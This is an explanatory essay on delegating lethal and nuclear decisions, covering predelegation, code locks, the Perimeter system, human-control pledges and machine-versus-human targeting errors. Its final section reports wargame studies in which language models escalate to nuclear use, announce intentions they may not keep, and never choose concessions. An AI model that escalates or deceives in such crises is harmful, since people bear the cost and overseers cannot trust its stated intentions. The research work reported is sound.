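Apart from the mention of missiles, the instructions did not distinguish nuclear attacks on American forces abroad from conventional ones. If Soviet bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany without using nuclear weapons, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war himself. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but American plans for a major war in Europe already assumed the early use of nuclear weapons.

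Eisenhower worked hard on the wording of the instructions to ensure that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". In June 1958 he told officials that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he conceded that the need for speed might require more delegation. According to a record published by the National Security Archive, he insisted that top commanders should not pass the authority down, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody.

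A February 1957 draft, reproduced in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, also limited commanders to military targets and to the size and number of weapons necessary. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, told the Atlantic commander to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. Recalling bombers gives commanders hours to correct a wrong order, but they cannot recall a ballistic missile after launch.

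These precautions limited who could act and how much force he could use. They did less to help him judge whether a confused report from the front described a major assault or a skirmish, which was the judgement most open to error. A commander who had also lost contact with Washington would have had to make that judgement with poor information, since the loss of contact could itself have meant either an attack or a broken cable.

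The political scientist Peter Roman, who called the policy "Ike's Hair Trigger", asked why civilian leaders had willingly accepted such dangers. Burr's partial answer is that Eisenhower believed the Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves, and that he trusted his top commanders. But if a real attack was very unlikely, a commander who thought the conditions applied would probably have been mistaken.

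Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, and worried that those governments might then restrict the use of nuclear weapons from their soil or expel American forces. The instructions stayed secret until the early 1980s. Papers described in the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept them in force. Some of the newspaper's sources said that elements of predelegation still existed in the late 1990s.

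The timing of a delegation matters as well as its limits. Giles Arceneaux, a scholar of nuclear command at the University of Colorado, argues that a state endangers stability if, early in a crisis, it gives lower commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons. More people can then make a fatal mistake when false reports are most believable. Eisenhower gave his permission before any crisis began, but commanders could act on it only after an attack.

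### Locks, keys and one president

Even a commander who has permission to use a weapon cannot make a mistake with it while it is disabled. In the later Cold War, American nuclear weapons at remote sites near possible battlefields had coded locks called Permissive Action Links, which kept the weapons inert until someone entered the right code. The locks guard against thieves and rogue officers, but they also make it more likely that a loyal crew will be unable to obey a genuine order because the code has not arrived.

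Holding the codes therefore matters more than being named in the rules. If a president predelegates authority to a general but keeps the codes in Washington, the general cannot act if Washington is destroyed. If the general already has the codes, only his obedience stops him from acting sooner. Feaver called the locks hardware, the rules about who holds the codes software, and the people "wetware". He said reviews had found faults in the rules and the people more often than in the equipment.

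He also described a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions by senior leaders give subordinates more reason to find ways around them so that they can do their jobs. In one example, according to the former launch officer Bruce Blair, the Strategic Air Command set the unlock codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until the late 1970s so that the locks would never delay a launch. The Air Force denies this, but if Blair was right, leaders in Washington wrongly believed that the locks were a safeguard.

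The two-person rule protects against one disloyal or deranged individual. In an underground Minuteman post, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in a second post must normally do the same. The rule makes a launch without orders much less likely if the officers' failings are unrelated, but any one of them can block a launch the president has ordered.

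The president has sole authority to order a launch or rescind the order, as the Carnegie Endowment explained. Officers check that an order really comes from him, but nobody has to agree with it. He can therefore order the launch of every missile on his own, even though firing just one normally takes four officers, who have no say in the decision.

The president's sole authority guards against generals who might start a nuclear war on their own, and against a committee that might not decide before the missiles land, but it leaves the country exposed to the president's bad judgement. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. A year later, in Richard Nixon's last weeks as president, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military to check with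 him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. The formal rules gave Schlesinger no veto, so this instruction also bypassed them, but it added a check, whereas the missile crews had supposedly removed one.

Reformers have proposed that another cabinet member certify some launch orders, or that the president be required to consult Congress first in certain situations. Feaver thought such ideas worth studying but urged great caution, because they raise constitutional questions and subordinates may work around them. The formula for referring decisions upward suggests that a second approval would do least damage when the president wants to use nuclear weapons first. If enemy missiles are already in flight, waiting for another signature may leave the country unable to retaliate. Delaying a first use will often do much less harm, while a wrong decision would be just as harmful.

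### Approval levels for air strikes

The American military has applied the same principle to conventional bombing by estimating how many civilians a strike will kill. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for any strike that planners thought likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld approved all of them. We can't tell from this whether the rule made a difference. Planners may have dropped their weakest proposals or chosen smaller bombs to avoid needing his approval, or Rumsfeld may have approved every request without scrutiny.

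In the later war against the Islamic State, the Pentagon let lower-level commanders approve strikes that put civilians at risk. USA Today reported in April 2016 that the American general in Baghdad could now make this decision, which had previously belonged to Central Command in Florida. The number of civilian deaths allowed varied with the target and the place, and in some areas it was 10. Delegation sped up approval, so fewer targets were lost, but it also left the weighing of civilian deaths to officers who were closer to the fighting and more anxious to help the troops in it.

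A threshold of this kind applies to each strike separately. A field commander could order ten attacks that planners expect to kill 25 people each, or 250 in total, but would have to refer a single attack expected to kill 31 to the secretary. Senior leaders who want to control the total harm would also need a limit for the whole campaign.

The threshold also counts only the bystanders planners expect to kill when they hit the intended target, not people who die because the target is wrong or people nobody has seen. In March 2017 American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on two snipers on a roof in Mosul. The building collapsed, killing more than 100 civilians sheltering inside. Military investigators said the planners had not known the civilians were there, and blamed the collapse on explosives that the Islamic State had stored in the house. A strike expected to kill no bystanders needs no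 senior approval, so approval levels offer the least protection when the information is worst.

Commanders can also avoid the rules on approval. American forces could skip much of the normal review when they were defending troops in immediate danger. An Air Force officer who reviewed the strikes of one secret task force in Syria told the New York Times that by late 2018 the task force was claiming self-defence for about 80 percent of its strikes. Some of those claims were surely true, but Feaver's paradox of control would lead us to expect heavy use of a fast exception when normal approval is slow.

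### Leaving decisions to people on the spot

Many armies, by contrast, have a tradition of mission command, in which a senior officer says what he wants to achieve and leaves his subordinates to decide how. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) traces it to Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff in the nineteenth century. Moltke's armies covered too much ground for one man to direct, so he gave general directives instead of detailed orders and encouraged junior officers to think for themselves. Between the world wars, the German army adopted this approach as its doctrine, called it *Auftragstaktik*, and expected even junior leaders to take the initiative.

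Mission command guards against orders that are out of date by the time they arrive, and against subordinates acting too late because they waited for permission to respond to an opportunity or a threat. But it also makes it more likely that someone will do what looks right locally but is wrong overall. The Soviet officers who shot down the U-2 over Cuba made such a decision.

General Charles Krulak, who commanded the US Marine Corps, gave this problem its best-known name in a 1999 article about the "strategic corporal". He imagined a young corporal leading a squad on a relief mission in an African country. Rival militias close in and a television crew is filming, so the corporal's next decision may affect the whole mission and his country's foreign policy. Krulak wanted the Marines to give corporals the training, character and trust to make such decisions well, rather than have generals make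 them.

The corporal is a problem for any rule that ties the rank needed to order a weapon's use to the weapon's power. His squad has rifles, and a general would never reserve the decision to fire those for himself. The harm comes from how other people react to the shot, and it depends on where and when the shot is fired. An army could refer all shooting decisions in sensitive places to senior commanders, but militias at a roadblock will not wait for the answer.

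Better communications have made it easier to take decisions away from corporals. Simonetti and Tripodi argue that once headquarters and squads see the same picture of the battlefield, a commander can turn from a coach guiding a team into a chess player moving pieces. They fear that political leaders will deal directly with the people fighting and bypass the staffs who would have advised them. That would give leaders more control but remove a check on their errors, because staff officers can warn them when a plan will not work.

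Central control also makes errors more likely to happen at the same time. A distant commander who decides for 50 platoons may be wrong less often than the platoons' own leaders, but misreading a screen once can send all 50 the wrong way. The army loses a way to learn, too, because it can no longer compare the results of platoons that tried different things.

Simonetti and Tripodi expect machines to speed up observing, interpreting and acting, while deciding will still need human judgement. This is hard to arrange because when machines shorten every other step, the person who decides becomes the main source of delay, and the pressure to do without him grows.

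### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to letting a machine order the use of nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s its leaders feared that American missiles could destroy Moscow within minutes, before anyone had ordered a reply. Soviet engineers built a system named Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications, and from two Americans who drew on his knowledge, Blair and the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand* (2009).

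By their accounts, the leadership had to switch the system on in a crisis. A few officers in a deep bunker then watched for two further conditions: loss of contact with the General Staff, and evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil from sensors that measured light, radiation, pressure and ground shaking. If all three conditions held, the officers were to launch command missiles, which would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to whatever nuclear forces had survived.

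The command missiles are the best-established part of the system. In a test in November 1984, one transmitted an order in flight and an intercontinental missile took off in response. The system went on duty in 1985, and Sergei Karakaev, the head of Russia's missile forces, told a newspaper in 2011 that it was still on duty. The United States also kept rockets for broadcasting launch orders from the 1960s until 1991, and people had to order their use, so a command missile does not imply that a machine decides.

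The role of the officers in the bunker is less certain. Yarynich maintained that they had to take the last step. Hoffman reported that the designers considered a fully automatic version but the leadership rejected it. Some accounts in the Russian press, however, describe a mode in which the system acts alone. No public document settles the question, and even less is known about what Russia has changed since the Soviet Union collapsed.

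Even if officers do take the last step, they may add little protection against the machine's errors. Petrov could compare a satellite alarm with a picture and with his idea of how a war would start, and his superiors had other sources. The Perimeter crew would be underground, cut off from the General Staff, and dependent on the system's own sensors. They could refuse to act, which is a real safeguard, but they would have almost no independent way to check whether the machine was right.

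Yarynich made a serious argument for Perimeter. A leader who fears that an attack will kill him before he can respond is under pressure to launch as soon as a warning arrives. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed, he can switch the system on and wait to see whether the warning is true. Perimeter would then reduce the risk of both failing to answer a real attack and launching on a false warning.

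How well the three conditions protect against error depends largely on how independent they are. In calm times, a system that the leadership has not switched on should do nothing, whatever its sensors detect. In a crisis, three conditions could protect hardly better than one, because the first already holds and a single accident could satisfy the other two. A nuclear weapon that exploded by mistake near Moscow would trip the sensors and might also destroy the lines to the General Staff.

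The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter an American attack. Eisenhower's instructions had the same weakness. Secrecy makes sense only if the purpose is to calm one's own leaders or to ensure revenge.

Some Americans have wanted a similar system. In 2019 the defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that faster and stealthier missiles might soon leave a president too little time to decide. They proposed an automated system, based on artificial intelligence, that would carry out responses the president had chosen beforehand. Feaver had already opposed the idea, saying that engineers had for decades been able to build a system with no people in the launch sequence, and that every generation of leaders had understood it would be "foolhardy in the extreme". People in the launch sequence add risks, but they can also catch errors.

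The two sides agree that time is short but differ over what to do. Feaver would spend money on missile defences and on communications that connect the president with his advisers at once, to give him more time. If such measures can give him even ten more minutes, that is a strong reason to prefer them, because most of the false alarms on record were recognised as false within that time. If they cannot, the remaining choice is between a machine that responds quickly and forces that can survive an attack and respond later. The United States already has many such forces in its submarines at sea, which weakens the case for the machine.

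### Promises to keep people in control

On November 16, 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting included a similar statement.

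Two months earlier, China had declined to sign a declaration on the same subject at a summit in Seoul, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The Seoul declaration, also not legally binding, called for human control and involvement in "all actions" that inform or carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons, while the statement with Biden covered only the decision itself. China may have had other reasons for refusing, but the statement's narrower wording leaves it free to automate its warning systems.

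The other recognised nuclear powers, Britain, France and Russia, have made their own commitments. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, quotes these and similar statements from India and Pakistan. It lists none from Israel or North Korea. Russia told the 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces, but it opposes putting the term "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define it.

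The Arms Control Association found that no major nuclear powers were then discussing how to put the principle into practice. After President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two countries would hold talks on AI, but gave no date. The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The 2024 statement therefore still has no definitions or inspections to support it. Inspections would be difficult in any case, because an inspector in a command bunker can't easily tell what the software does.

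American law contains a general principle but no ban. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that artificial intelligence should not weaken the rule that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy also covers the checks that confirm a message comes from the command authorities, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. Congress gave the section the heading "Sense of Congress", a label it normally uses for opinions rather than commands.

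In 2026 several members of Congress tried to go further. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes a March bill that would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons and leave the decision "solely with the Commander in Chief". In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar prohibition into its defence bill for 2027. As Liang reported, the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

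*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had got no further than committee. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was still a bill in a text dated December 8, 2026. On that date no statute banned AI from the decision to launch.

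Presidential policy goes further than the statute, though a president can change it without asking Congress. In May 2026 the Trump administration said that the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Including "informing" matters because false information caused the American alarms of 1979 and 1980. If the policy covered only execution, software could detect an attack, judge it real and recommend a response, as long as the president then gave the order.

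The Senate committee's ban also would not cover the information on which people base a launch decision. It would outlaw a fully automatic Perimeter but would probably allow the version that Yarynich described, in which machines report that the country is under attack and officers with no other source of information decide whether to launch.

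## Whether machines would make fewer or larger mistakes than commanders

The promises to keep people in control concern nuclear weapons. For drones, missiles and air-defence systems, some writers want armies to delegate more decisions to machines, which they think would kill fewer people by mistake. Two of the best-known advocates are Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who enforced the no-fly zone over northern Iraq in the late 1990s.

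Supporters of delegating lethal decisions to machines argue that people attack the wrong targets because they are afraid, angry, tired or rushed. Machines feel no fear or anger and do not tire, and engineers can test them before anyone relies on them. By this reasoning, machines would wrongly kill fewer people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin claimed only that machines could follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do, not that they would be perfect.

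### Fear, anger and fatigue

Arkin's evidence included a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by US Army medical staff. About one in ten soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians, and soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that hunger, stress, lack of sleep and time pressure also distort human decisions.

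Many wrong attacks have other causes, though. The planners who bombed the house in Mosul did not know that civilians were sheltering in it, and a calm machine with the same information would have bombed it too. Deptula also argued that accidental deaths from autonomous weapons would be minor compared with the atrocities of Russia and Hamas. But those killings were deliberate, and an army that wants to kill civilians can program its machines to do so, whereas some soldiers refuse such orders.

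Feelings can also stop an attack. Scharre recounted a case from the 1999 Kosovo war in which an American crew was steering a missile by remote control towards a reported Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer turned the missile into an empty field, whereas a machine that checked only the coordinates would have hit the church.

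Arkin's best argument is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint may fire at a car that turns out to be harmless because waiting could cost him his life. If the car threatens only a robot, failing to stop a real attack does far less harm, so the army can demand much stronger proof before the robot fires. However, a remote-controlled robot offers the same advantage while a person still decides, as long as its radio link works. The advantage disappears when the machine guards people, as air-defence systems do.

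Deptula also expects machines to make weapons more accurate, so that armies can use smaller explosive charges. Over Iraq, he ordered attacks with bombs that contained no explosive, to destroy air-defence weapons that the Iraqis had placed beside protected sites. Using less explosive reduces the harm to bystanders when the target is right. His claim that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate, since by definition they "can select targets", is much weaker because a weapon can select targets by a bad rule.

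### What tests can establish

On McNamara's premise about learning, machines have a real advantage over commanders. Engineers can run software through thousands of simulated attacks to count its errors, and when they find a fault they can correct every copy. A general cannot be tested by fighting the same battle a thousand times, and an army has to teach the same lesson again to each new class of officers.

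Testing covers only the conditions that someone thought to include. Scharre described how the computers on eight F-22 fighters all shut down as the planes crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Nobody had tested how the software would handle the crossing. He also cited estimates that ordinary software has 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing can cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rates 2,000 to 10,000 errors would remain. Most of these would never cause a problem, but testers cannot know which ones will.

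Image-recognition software can also fail in ways that people do not expect. In one experiment that Scharre described, a program identified images as animals with more than 99.6 percent confidence, although they looked to people like static or wavy lines. An operator who has watched such a program perform well on ordinary pictures cannot predict that kind of error.

An enemy will look for the conditions that the testers missed. He can feed the sensors false data, or learn how the software reacts and provoke the reaction he wants. People fall for tricks too. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, recognition software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but developers have to keep retraining it as the enemy adapts. A new decoy that fools one copy of the software will probably fool every copy until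 developers retrain it.

Testing judgement is harder than testing recognition, because someone has to decide what the right answer was. *WARBENCH* (2026) scores language models, the software behind chatbots, on 136 military scenarios. Experts in military law turned legal principles into yes-or-no checklists, which three language models used to judge the answers. On a sample of 27 scenarios, pairs of judges agreed 87 percent of the time. Such a test can catch the violations that the experts foresaw. *WARBENCH* describes its test as a measure of basic decision-making and legal compliance, not full military competence.

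Even if machines pass good tests and make fewer errors per attack than people, they would wrongly kill more people if armies used them to make many more attacks. Deptula expects faster attacks to shorten wars and so reduce deaths on both sides. That may happen when one side is much faster, but if both sides speed up equally, the only result may be more attacks per day.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

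The *Vincennes*'s Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and controls the ship's missiles, had worked. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing past 12,000 feet and transmitting a civilian code, but sailors in the combat centre reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, others interpreted later information to fit. Psychologists call this scenario fulfilment. Arkin cited the *Vincennes* as an example of an error that machines could avoid.

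A machine would almost certainly have registered the climb correctly, but whether it held fire would have depended on the rule its programmers had written. A rule against shooting at any climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have saved the airliner, but an Iranian fighter could have exploited it by sending such a code. A rule that treated every aircraft from Bandar Abbas as hostile if it came close and ignored radio warnings would have killed the same 290 people, because the airliner did not answer the warnings. The programmers would also have had in mind a threat missed a year earlier, when an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors.

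The captain of the USS *Sides*, a nearby frigate, was under less pressure and correctly judged that the aircraft was not a threat. Investigators recommended showing altitude on the large screens in the combat centre, since the crew had been reading it from small ones. A machine would probably have avoided the misreading on the *Vincennes*, but a better display might have prevented it too.

### The Black Hawks over Iraq

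In April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The pilots first used an electronic system that sends a coded signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The helicopters were using the wrong code for the area, and a second type of signal also failed to produce a steady answer, for reasons investigators never fully established. The pilots then flew past the helicopters and mistook them by eye for Hinds, Soviet-built gunships that Iraq used. The Black Hawks were carrying external fuel tanks, which made them look more like Hinds.

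The crew of an AWACS, a radar plane that was supposed to control flights in the zone, had been in contact with the Black Hawks earlier but did not warn the fighters.

The pilots therefore had worse information than the crew of the *Vincennes*. A machine that relied only on the coded signals would also have found no sign that the helicopters were friendly. Image-recognition software might have told a Black Hawk from a Hind, but only if its engineers had trained it on pictures of Black Hawks with the extra tanks. A much simpler program that compared each radar contact with a list of friendly flights would have been more dependable, and could have warned the pilots that two Army helicopters were in the area.

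Such a program would check the pilots without deciding whether to fire. On the *Vincennes*, an automatic warning that the supposed attacker was climbing would have served the same purpose. Both disasters show how badly people can judge under pressure. But the most obvious remedy in each case was a machine that corrects a person, so the disasters are weaker evidence for letting a machine decide alone.

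### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft in a little over a week. The first error was in the software, and people failed to correct it. Scharre used these cases to show how accidents happen in complex weapons.

In late March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The electronic identification system should have revealed the mistake, but the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said the system "performed very poorly". The same fault had appeared in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

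The battery could not fire without human approval, which its operator gave. An Army investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that the software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

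After this, commanders kept the Patriots on standby to prevent automatic launches. On April 2 one battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the system from standby to ready, either not knowing or forgetting that the battery was in automatic mode and would fire at once. The battery launched a missile at the false target, but the missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators could not establish why it had homed in on the fighter.

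Two of the 11 targets that Patriots fired at during the invasion, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. Army investigators called that unacceptable. But 60 Patriot batteries were in the field while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times, they shot down one friendly aircraft per million observations. A pilot about to fly past a battery would care most about the rate per observation, while an officer deciding whether to approve a launch would care most about the share of engagements that were wrong. With only 11 engagements, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 52 percent.

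Scharre's idea of damage potential concerns what happens after the first error, when every copy of the weapon may share the fault. Suppose a flaw made 60 fully automatic batteries each shoot down one friendly aircraft an hour. The army would lose about 10 aircraft if officers stopped the batteries after 10 minutes, and 180 if they took three hours.

Patriot operators failed to prevent either of the 2003 shootdowns, but Scharre argued that they kept two errors from becoming a massacre of friendly pilots. The unusual sequence of events that killed the F/A-18 pilot was very unlikely to happen again, but the Tornado's misclassification could have recurred whenever another aircraft whose identification system had failed flew a similar path. The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired first and destroyed the radar without killing anyone.

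This is a stronger argument for letting people halt the weapon than for requiring them to approve each shot. A supervised automatic Patriot with a reliable off switch might have limited the damage just as well. Scharre's argument also does not settle which kind of weapon makes more errors overall. He allowed that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one that people control, but warned that its rare failures could be far worse. His worst case remains hypothetical, since no army has lost large numbers of its own aircraft to a fleet of faulty autonomous weapons. The Army later corrected the problems in the Patriot and in its crews' training that had led to the shootdowns.

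### Measured performance

Public figures on how well military software identifies targets are scarce. In the best-known comparison, published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training data came largely from deserts, and the system did worse elsewhere. Image recognition has improved since then, so this result is mainly of historical interest. Newer public figures, mostly from Ukraine, do not compare people and machines on the same identification task.

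According to *Smart weapons*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, software from the ministry's Avengers Labs platform detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment in drone video and takes 2.2 seconds to find each item. Developers on the platform train their models on 5 million labelled battlefield frames. The ministry did not give a false-alarm rate or comparable figures for people watching the same video.

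As with missile warnings, the false-alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate. Suppose a drone films 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian ones. Software with a 70 percent detection rate will report 14 of the military vehicles. If it mistakes one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for military ones, it will also report about one civilian vehicle. If it mistakes one in 50, it will report about 20, and more than half of its proposed targets will be civilian. The same software would be much safer on a battlefield with few civilian vehicles.

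The evidence on steering is better. Many Ukrainian drones now need a pilot only until someone has chosen the target, after which software steers them the rest of the way. CSIS reported that this raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so Ukrainian forces can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Russia had similar drones by mid-2025, but the Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that both sides had difficulty developing and using the technology.

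How much software improves the hit rate depends on which pilots it is compared with. In 2024 a Ukrainian official said that most units were hitting with 30 to 50 percent of their piloted drones, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 percent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Software that hits 75 percent of the time would be about twice as good as an average unit and more than seven times as good as such a novice. The official blamed most of the misses on jamming, which software can overcome because it needs no radio link on the final approach. The case for delegating this part of an attack is therefore strong, and Ukraine acted on it. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that AI guided about 0.5 percent of Ukraine's drones, and that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have such guidance.

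These are hit rates, however, and as with accurate bombs, better aim does not help when the target is wrong. If operators choose the wrong target for five drones in 100, raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent leaves the share of hits that land on wrong targets at 5 percent, but the drones hit five times as many wrong targets. In Ukraine a person still chooses the target, so higher hit rates are weak evidence of whether software would choose better.

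CSIS found reasons to think that software could also help with identification. It can now lock on to targets from an average of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and it reduces the burden on tired or unskilled operators. But its developers still struggle with sensors that fail in bad weather and with fast-moving or camouflaged targets.

### Machines reacting to machines

All the errors so far involved one side's weapons. If both sides used autonomous weapons, each machine might treat the other's defensive move as an attack and respond before any officer could intervene, and a skirmish could grow into a battle nobody had ordered. No case of this in war is well documented, and the evidence comes from financial markets and games.

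On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10 percent within minutes. An initial government report traced the fall to an automated program that made a very large sale in 20 minutes instead of several hours, and to other trading programs that reacted to it. Outside researchers disputed that account, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre concluded that the interaction of trading programs at least made the crash worse.

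Stock exchanges now automatically halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and did so more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Scharre pointed out that no comparable authority can stop both sides in a war. Each army could limit its own machines, for example by requiring an officer to reauthorize them after a few attacks, but it would fear losing to an enemy with no such limit.

Comparing autonomous weapons to trading programs exaggerates the speed of most weapons. A trading program can place thousands of orders in a second, whereas a drone has to fly to its target and an army eventually runs out of drones. Officers would usually have minutes or hours to notice that something was wrong. Missile defence leaves them much less time, so the danger of mistakes multiplying before they notice is more realistic there.

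### Crisis games played by language models

Researchers have also had language models play leaders in simulated crises. In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of those models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and that in rare cases an arms race ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

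A newer tournament by Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three models against one another as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn both sides chose at the same moment from about 30 options, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie. The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached a given level:

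| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. The count includes every move above that level, even threats of a larger strike, so it may slightly overstate how often a model used a nuclear weapon. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

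The models reached all-out war three times, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more violent one. Only that player was told, so the opponent could not tell the accident from a deliberate attack. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of limited nuclear strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games. These results are the closest thing to evidence about opposing machines, but the designer built the accidents into the game, and both sides always moved at the same time, so neither could gain from acting faster.

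GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold 17 percent of the time in games without a deadline, and it lost all of those games to the other two models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time. The deadline games also had different plots, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure. Still, the result weakens the claim that machines are immune to haste. A deadline in a model's instructions can affect its choices much as panic affects a person's, even though the model feels no panic.

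Jensen and colleagues found far less nuclear use. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios as multiple-choice questions, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times. The models selected nuclear use in under 2 percent of their answers and a threat of nuclear use in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

Much of the gap between 95 percent and 2 percent arises because Payne counted whole games and Jensen counted single answers. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions in each. If every decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of the games would include at least one nuclear use. The models and rules also differed. Payne's models had to win territory against opponents who escalated, whereas Jensen's made only one decision.

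Neither study had human players. Payne called the rates of nuclear use in his study remarkably high by historical standards, since no leader has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers. But real leaders feared real deaths, so the fair comparison is with people playing the same game, who have no such fear.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human experts in a war game without nuclear options. They had 214 national security experts play out a crisis near Taiwan in 48 teams, and ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o through the same scenario. In its second half, an American AI weapon misfires and kills Chinese militiamen. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon for automatic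 targeting, but all three models were also more likely to hold fire unless the other side shot first. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

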